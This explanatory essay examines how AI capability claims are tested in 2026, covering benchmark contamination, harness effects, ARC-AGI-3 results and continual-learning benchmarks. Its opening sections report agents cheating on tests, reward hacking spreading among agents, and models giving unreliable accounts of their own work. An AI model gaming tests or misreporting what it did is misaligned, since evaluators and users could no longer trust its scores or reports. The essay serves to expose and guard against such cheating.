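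Subtracting these percentages from benchmark scores would be a mistake. A high rate shows that an agent readily cheats when it can, but whether it cheated on a particular benchmark depends on whether cheating was possible and whether anyone checked. The rates do help show which scores to suspect. There is much more reason to suspect an unchecked score from Gemini 3.8 Flash than one from GPT-6.2 Astra, though GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate doesn't automatically apply to the original GPT-6 Astra.

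The same agents can also behave very differently under different conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and over 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Testers may therefore see far more cheating when agents can share their work.

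### Passing the tests with poor work

An agent can follow all the rules and still score higher than its work deserves if the grading is weak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program's code, which project maintainers accept or reject.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore scored the AI fixes relative to that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected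 fixes were merely untidy, but others broke something else or failed to fix the bug.

This is strong evidence that passing the tests was too low a standard, but weaker evidence about the limits of AI. The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for the best models of December 2026.

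### Scores that are too low

Some test flaws make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. One task required a function with a particular name that the instructions didn't mention, so many correct solutions failed. The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the whole benchmark. An excellent programmer with no memory of the original fixes might therefore have scored only about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The remaining 19 points were a poor measure of what AI couldn't do.

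Small budgets can also hide ability. In 2024, the organisers of a contest on an early ARC benchmark offered $600,000 for a program that scored at least 84% within strict limits on computing, but no entry succeeded. Soon afterwards, o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set of puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The contest's limits would have concealed what the model could do, though someone interested in efficiency could reasonably object to the price. The problem is worse for long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues give costs of about $1,000 and $20,000 for two individual projects, so hardly anyone could afford a benchmark with hundreds of them.

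Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. A website may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors, which stops an agent that could have completed the rest of the task. A poor harness can have a similar effect, as the 37-point difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results suggests. When Mitchell's group presented ConceptARC puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but gave the wrong answer because they misjudged the grid's size. Psychologists would call this a failure of performance rather than competence.

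### What makes a test convincing

Test designers can prevent or expose most of these errors, but every safeguard has a cost.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, newly written tasks | Contamination | Experts have to keep writing tasks, and outsiders can't check them for faults |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Changing the pass mark to suit the result | Designers may discover a flaw when it is too late to correct it |
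| Comparable human baseline | Treating the test's own difficulty or noise as a weakness of AI | Skilled people have to do the same tasks under similar conditions |
| Several harnesses | Confusing the model's ability with the quality of its software | Each harness adds engineering work and computing |
| Repeated runs | Luck | The bill grows with every run |
| Published logs | Undetected cheating, and failures caused by irrelevant obstacles | Reviewers need time and expertise, and the logs can reveal hidden tasks |
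| Independent administration | Selective reporting by developers | Testers need funding and access to the models |

The strictest protection against contamination would be to control what the model learns from. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests training a system only on material from before a particular discovery, such as the design of Bitcoin, and then testing whether it can produce equivalent work. This test would be very convincing, but someone would have to train a whole model for it and keep out all later material. Writing new tasks after a model's training has ended is much cheaper. But developers can still train to the test if the new tasks have the same format as the old ones, so designers have to change the kind of task as well.

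METR's study shows how much a human baseline can matter. Measured against the human fixes, the average gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' decisions was 24 percentage points. It would have been 35 if METR had assumed that maintainers would accept every good fix, so nearly a third of that larger gap came from the maintainers' own strictness or inconsistency.

Logs are probably the best defence against cheating, since models' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of them. It warns that these checks delay results and that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to notice. Kapoor and colleagues want testers to publish the logs and to state in advance how much human help is allowed. Publishing logs suits their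 open-world evaluations, which are long real-world tasks that researchers study closely, but it is difficult when a test's questions must stay hidden. Testers could compromise by publishing the logs for a sample of tasks and then retiring those tasks.

A test's independence from AI developers is a matter of degree. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps the questions secret, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI's audits were in-house, yet they undermined a benchmark it had created and another it had recommended. Developers can produce trustworthy evidence, especially when it goes against their interests, but outsiders should be able to repeat the work.

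A test could have all seven safeguards and still measure the wrong ability. A bar exam with secret questions, honest candidates and independent examiners wouldn't show whether an AI could look after a client. To find out whether a test measures the right ability, researchers have to compare its scores with results outside the test, as METR did when it asked maintainers which fixes they would accept.

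## Can AI master an unfamiliar task as efficiently as a person?

François Chollet thinks any test of skill has the same problem as giving an AI a bar exam. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If a person learns a board game in an evening and a program needs ten million practice games to play equally well, the person is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

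To compare how efficiently two learners master a task, a tester must consider what each knew at the start, how much experience each received, and how much the task differs from anything they had seen before. Starting knowledge is the hardest to equalise, because a language model has read more than any person could. Chollet addresses this by using tasks that need only "core knowledge", which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects continue to exist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things act with a goal.

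In December 2024, he also wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A sceptic can apply this criterion by designing a task, checking that ordinary people can do it, and giving it to the best models.

### The first two ARC benchmarks

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 alongside his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Scores rose slowly, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which Chollet called "a surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had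 reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, suspects that practice accounts for part of this success. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit the fixed format. A model can invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles.

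### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize launched the third version on 25 March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. An AI player learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

The player therefore has to start by exploring. It might press a key and see a coloured block move, then find that the block stops at some cells but not others. It uses these observations to infer the rules and guess what counts as a win, then plans a route there and revises the guess if the plan fails. The game pauses between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

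The first level is easy enough that random key presses occasionally win it. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. One maze-like game, for example, has guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra play it with a tool for running code, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

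The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" so that memorised knowledge would not help. They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

### The scoring rule and the human baseline

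ARC Prize counts how many actions a player needs to finish each level on first contact. At launch, it scored a level like this:

level score = min(1, human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score for each level is the human figure for actions divided by the AI's number of actions, squared, which heavily penalizes trial and error. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matched the human figure on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%.

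These percentages are easy to misread because an AI could finish every level of every game and still score 25% if it took twice as many actions as the human baseline. To save money, ARC Prize also stops an AI on any level where it reaches five times the median human action count, so in practice the 100-action attempt above would usually score zero.

ARC Prize got the human figures by testing nearly 500 members of the public in person in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each person had one attempt at each game, with the same information as the AI. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed all its levels.

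The claim "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed the game in only 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The public games are also easier than the others. Some players may have given up early, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Even so, "easy for humans" here means that some ordinary people can do each task, not that most can do all of them.

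In April, ARC Prize changed the human figure in the formula from the second-best player's action count on each level to the median among players who completed the level. The second-best count had sometimes depended on a lucky early choice. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good results on other levels could make up for one weak level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The best AI models were scoring below 1% at the time, so ARC Prize wasn't changing the standard to suit a result. The median is still fairly demanding because it excludes players who failed.

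### From under 1% to saturation

The table gives the main results on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% | Standard |
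| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

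ARC Prize has studied recordings of the games as well as the scores. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings along with the models' reasoning. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Opus 4.8 saw objects and systems where its predecessor had seen pictures, but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Opus 5 then completed five public games that no model had beaten, four of them at or above human level. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had translated tasks into algebraic notation, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

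With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI might learn to finish the games but would still need much more exploration than people. It now says that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out the rules.

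The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists them without identifying the harness used. Its score for the original GPT-6 models, 99.95%, matches the adapter result, so the other scores above 97% are probably adapter results too. Smaller models are still far behind. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploring, although the harness could account for part of this gap.

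### Is the second harness a fair aid?

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame contains 4,096 cells, so even the record of past moves went back only about 40 frames.

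OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one for compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

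The ban on custom harnesses is justified because a score achieved with one can partly measure the intelligence of the people who built it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The higher score depended on a strategy the researchers had supplied, which suited some games and not others. The provider adapter contains no such strategy, and it worked on almost every hidden game.

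ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. A person who knew they would forget their thoughts after each move could write good notes, and deciding what to write down is part of intelligence. On this view, Astra's 62.7% reflects a weakness that the adapter hides.

But the human testers did not have this handicap, since they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter therefore allows a fairer comparison with people. Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. It probably scored higher with reasoning off because a model then does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness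 keeps. If so, some of the low scores mostly reflect where the model did its thinking.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness made a large difference to Astra's score, but Sol, an earlier model, had the same two memory features in July and scored only 38.3% on easier games, far below 99.9%.

The headline is a better criticism of how OpenAI presented the improvement. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, complained that OpenAI's launch chart showed Sol's standard-harness score of 7.8%, although OpenAI itself estimated that Sol would get about 30% with the harness it used for Astra. With the same harness for both models, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness, or from about 30% to 99.9% on OpenAI's, and either is very large for a single model generation.

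Giving an AI tools for writing code is harder to defend as fair, because the human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad. Astra had such tools when it wrote its maze programs, but that experiment was separate from the two headline runs.

### What does the cost matter?

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. By this comparison, the AI cost roughly 27 times as much. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a human brain uses, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. This second comparison isn't very informative, because the price of using Astra has to cover hardware and other business costs as well as power.

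ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* argues that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources, and it plots every score against its cost. Taken literally, that standard would still make Astra much less efficient than a person. But Chollet's theory is mainly about how much experience a learner needs, and on that measure Astra did better than the median successful player. Cost is also a poor long-term objection, since o3 needed nearly $5,000 to solve a single grid puzzle in 2024 and Astra can now learn and finish an entire game for a fraction of that.

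### Did the models learn the games or practise for them?

Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 after its release, but just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. This could mean that models have become much better learners in general, or that developers trained them on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

Developers had a motive to prepare their models for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores for their models in 2025. Developers also had the means, since anyone can study the 25 public games and generate thousands more in the same format. ARC Prize tried to limit the benefit by making the hidden games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Testing a commercial model also sends the hidden games to the developer's servers, which creates a small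 risk of leaks.

There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI trained Astra on imitation games. Results in other formats make a general improvement more likely. Claude models did well in the invented text games of *Learn2Play Bench*, which look nothing like ARC's grids. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. These results don't show how much Astra gained from practice. ARC Prize could investigate by changing the interface in ways that people would hardly notice, such as by replacing the square cells with hexagons or presenting the same rules in a different visual style. If the AI's scores fell sharply and people's did not, that would suggest the AI had learned the format.

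As recently as April, ARC Prize argued that AI could reason well only in domains where it had enough knowledge and could check its answers exactly, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". It designed its games to need almost no such knowledge. Unless Astra had practised on very similar games, its result is strong evidence that AI reasoning is less tied to familiar subjects than ARC Prize thought.

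### Why ARC Prize called it a milestone but not AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. In September, it called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but it did not change that position. It defines AGI as a system that could learn anything a person can, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 cover only a narrow range of skills.

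The games are also more predictable and clearly defined than most of life. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal that at least two people have reached. In a new restaurant manager's job, by contrast, staff may react differently to the same request on different days, it can take months to find out whether a new menu was a mistake, and the owner may not have decided what success would look like. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus similarly wrote that he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". These differences are a good reason not to infer AGI from ARC-AGI-3 alone, though they don't diminish what Astra did in the games.

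Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expected AGI sooner, though he doesn't seem to have given a new date. His revision is significant because he designed the test to expose what AI lacked.

Chollet's criterion for AGI will be harder to apply from now on. ARC Prize says it is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Most people can't improve an AI system, and few produce important inventions. If ARC Prize turned to these tasks because it could no longer find tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, that would be a sign, by Chollet's criterion, that AGI was near.

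It's too early to conclude that there are no more tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 reported that thinking of new games was often harder than building them, but they had limited themselves to wordless, turn-based puzzles that a person can finish in about 20 minutes. The criterion applies to every kind of task, including those that depend on remembering what a colleague explained last week or noticing that a caller is lying. AI hasn't met it if the best models reliably fail even one task that ordinary people find easy.

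## Does AI improve with experience over long interactions?

ARC Prize's games test learning over about 20 minutes of human play, but most jobs last for months or years, and people get better at them with experience. Researchers call this continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says many researchers see AI's lack of it as a big obstacle to truly general AI, perhaps the biggest.

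### What makes a worker valuable?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He said he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to help produce his show. He concluded that it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of language models, and that stodgy managers were not the only reason big companies were holding back. He called continual learning "a huge bottleneck".

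Patel explains the problem with an analogy, which TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) paraphrases. A child who has never played the saxophone tries to play a piece and fails. A different child then tries, with written notes on what the first one did wrong. No matter how many children follow or how good the notes get, none of them will become a musician. A language model that starts each session afresh is in the same position as each new child.

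Patel added an example from biology in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed what makes people worth employing. A new member of the lab learns how that lab prepares its slides, and then the next small task, without anyone building a training programme for each one. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, and that these change from one day to the next.

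Patel also cites AI companies' spending on elaborate practice environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which he argues would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. This part of the argument is weaker, because even an excellent learner would be cheaper to run if its developer taught it common software once instead of leaving every copy to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

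One critic, commenting below the December essay, suggests that models may not need to learn as people do. With enough varied training, an agent could enter a new workplace and figure things out as it went, keeping notes in its files. The critic adds that thousands of copies could pool what they learn, so AI as a whole might master a job faster than a person even if each copy learned slowly. Another critic, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. A third, Mowshowitz, writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that in his own use of AI, once he has figured out how to make it do something, "it's done".

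The saxophone analogy is most convincing for skills that people can't put into words. Much of what a new bookkeeper learns, such as which supplier always invoices late, would fit in a note. A language model also differs from a child who has never held the instrument, because it starts with most of the general skills and mainly lacks details specific to the workplace. Whether notes are enough therefore depends on the job and on how well models write and use them.

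Forecasts for continual learning differ widely. Two months after Patel's June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

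### Changing the model or keeping notes

An AI system can keep what it has learned in two places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers adjust the weights during training and normally freeze them before release, so telling a chatbot that it made a mistake does not change them.

Updating a model's weights after release would be the closest equivalent to human learning, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it knows about different tasks in the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can overwrite what the network needed for an old one. Researchers described this effect in small networks in 1989, and Transformer reports that it still occurs in large language models. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new. They can also keep the original weights fixed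 and train a small set of extra ones, a technique called LoRA, but this works poorly for large changes in skill.

Google has tried more ambitious designs. Its Titans architecture pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input. A later design, Nested Learning, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google demonstrated it on a model hundreds of times smaller than the estimated size of a leading commercial model.

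The second place is outside the weights, in whatever the harness stores. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both routes with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness stores, and e for a new experience. The rule U turns the old weights and stored material into new ones. With frozen weights, θ′ equals θ, so all learning has to happen in s.

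Besides the full history, summaries and notes, a harness can keep past sessions in a searchable database, or save "skills" (written procedures or scripts) for later use. OpenAI introduced a combination of these with Astra in Codex, its coding tool. Repeated summarizing can lose the reason a fix failed, so Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

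Notes have some advantages over changed weights. A manager can read, correct and delete them, and a new note doesn't damage the model's other abilities. But the agent has to write down the right thing, find it again, and recognise when it applies.

### Why recalling a fact is not enough

Suppose a theatre club's treasurer tells a bookkeeping agent in March that refunds for cancelled shows never have receipts. A memory test might ask the agent in April what the treasurer said about refunds. The agent could answer correctly and still list refunds as missing receipts in April, because it didn't consult its note of this while doing the accounts. The treasurer would have to check the April accounts to find out whether the agent had improved.

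Tests of recall are still useful, since an agent can't apply what it has forgotten. One composite measure of AGI scores long-term memory separately, and GPT-5 received zero on that part. But a perfect score on recall would not answer Patel's main question.

The fairest way to test whether a bookkeeping agent improves with experience is to compare two copies of it on the April accounts, one with its experience from March and one without. A rise in its score from March to April wouldn't settle the question, because April's accounts may be easier or the agent may have been good at bookkeeping from the start.

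### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), released in June, is a benchmark built around this comparison. It covers six domains: software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In each, an agent works through a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. The structure is specific to the test, so the agent has to discover it and can't know it from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that the agent could learn something from early problems that would help with later ones.

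In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a set of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and recorded prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and it earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that learns the conventions should soon need very few. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent must notice and discard knowledge that is out of date.

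Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every problem. From the average rewards they calculate a learning gain:

learning gain = (reward with experience − reward without it) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without it)

If an agent averages 0.60 with experience and 0.45 without it, and the maximum is 1, experience added 0.15 out of a possible 0.55, a learning gain of 27%. Dividing by the possible improvement avoids penalising agents that already score well without experience. An agent that scores 0.90 without experience can add only 0.10, but if it does, its learning gain is 100%.

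The table shows the average learning gain across the six domains for the two models that the team tested with the most kinds of memory.

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Learning gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, with the full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
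| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context, with the full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts long histories | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

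Plain context gave the best result of any system, although Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top few systems is uncertain. ACE did much worse. With the same model, it cost over three times as much as plain context for less than half the gain. Asawa and colleagues found that the memory systems often stored false generalisations or outdated beliefs, whereas plain context at least preserved the original evidence.

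Plain context might still not be enough for a job. The sequences contain only tens of problems, so most of the history fits in the context window, but a year of work would not.

The 25.4% is an average of very uneven results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context clearly learned to forecast sales and to map which radio channels were in use, but it gained little in poker, software engineering or the outbreak studies. Agents also stuck with early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. GPT-5.4 with plain context carried over almost nothing useful to the first problem after a change, so nearly all its gain came from practising on problems of the same kind.

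For many of the tasks, the best way to learn is unknown, so even a perfect learner might score well below 100%. The score therefore doesn't mean that the models have a quarter of human ability. The models also date from early 2026, and much has changed since.

### A board game that AI could not learn until it could

Epoch AI has followed the change over several months with EBR-bench, which uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game Epoch AI uses. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play this part once, and may need dozens of attempts to master it. An AI agent gets the rulebook and a folder for notes. In the standard version of the test, the agent plays ten times and only the last two attempts count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

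Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played up to 30 times and showed no improvement. They also experimented little. Players build a deck of cards before each attempt, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, but the agents kept returning to a few types of deck.

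The agents' tactics were also poor. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for expert play. When Epoch AI gave the agents strategy advice from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad note-taking couldn't have been the whole problem. A later, more explicit guide helped more.

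At that stage, the only human comparison was one expert's recollection of scoring 20. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a study that Epoch AI then ran with human players. Between 15 July and 15 August, 15 people with varying experience of the game played it through an interface much like the one the agents used, and two dropped out. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

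Epoch AI reports that in September Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Other models had used the card less effectively. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September, saying it wanted to measure learning across the whole game and not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

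There is a good reason to ban the card: a perfect score doesn't show that an agent learned from experience, because an agent that spotted the card on its first attempt would do just as well without practice. Still, changing the rules after an AI succeeds can seem unfair, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the retroactive change was unfortunate. Using the card was legitimate, and the best human player had used it too. The ban also makes the comparison slightly unfair to AI, since people set their scores with the card available.

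Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, reviewed the July version and called the game "extremely well constructed", but thought the set-up made learning needlessly hard. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it considers managing notes and preparing for compaction to be abilities an agent needs for long tasks. It accepted that current models could probably learn more than the benchmark shows.

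Epoch AI adopted a better measure of learning. It takes an agent's score after eight practice attempts and subtracts its score in a separate run of only two attempts, where the agent has to do its best immediately. At the time of the audit, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more.

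Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives out of 21 is substantial. By Continual Learning Bench's measure, it is at least 24% of the available headroom, and more if the model completed any objectives without practice. Gains of two or three objectives are harder to interpret, because Epoch AI found in August that changing how much history the harness kept before compacting it could move some models' scores by one to three objectives.

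### Building on yesterday's work

A board game can show whether an agent learns, but *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to the jobs Patel is concerned with. Over 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", each made of five assignments from the same job. In one, an agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a published processor design. The agent first lists the fixes in later versions, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter. Next, it adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought the chip.

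An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. In the easier of the two versions, an agent that fails learns which broad category it fell short in and gets one more try. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. Without feedback and the second try, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20% of the ladders.

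These figures overstate how often Opus 5 failed, because they count every level an agent doesn't reach as a failure. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 attempted 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. An agent with a steady 76% chance of passing each level would complete about 25% of the ladders, which is close to what Opus 5 did.

A steady pass rate might mean that experience made no difference, or that it helped just enough to offset the greater difficulty of later levels. The ladders that Opus 5 could continue may also have been the easier ones. The exam can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't separate learning from prior skill, because a model that already knew a profession well could pass all five levels without learning anything from the first four. The difference between the two versions measures the combined value of feedback and a second try. *Continual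 Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents gain by carrying knowledge between ladders would take a matched run that wiped their stored material before each one.

Grading errors may also have lowered the scores. An AI agent graded the work and agreed with people on 96.9% of individual checklist items, but a typical checklist had 27 items, so occasional wrong verdicts could fail a fair amount of acceptable work.

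### When experience helps

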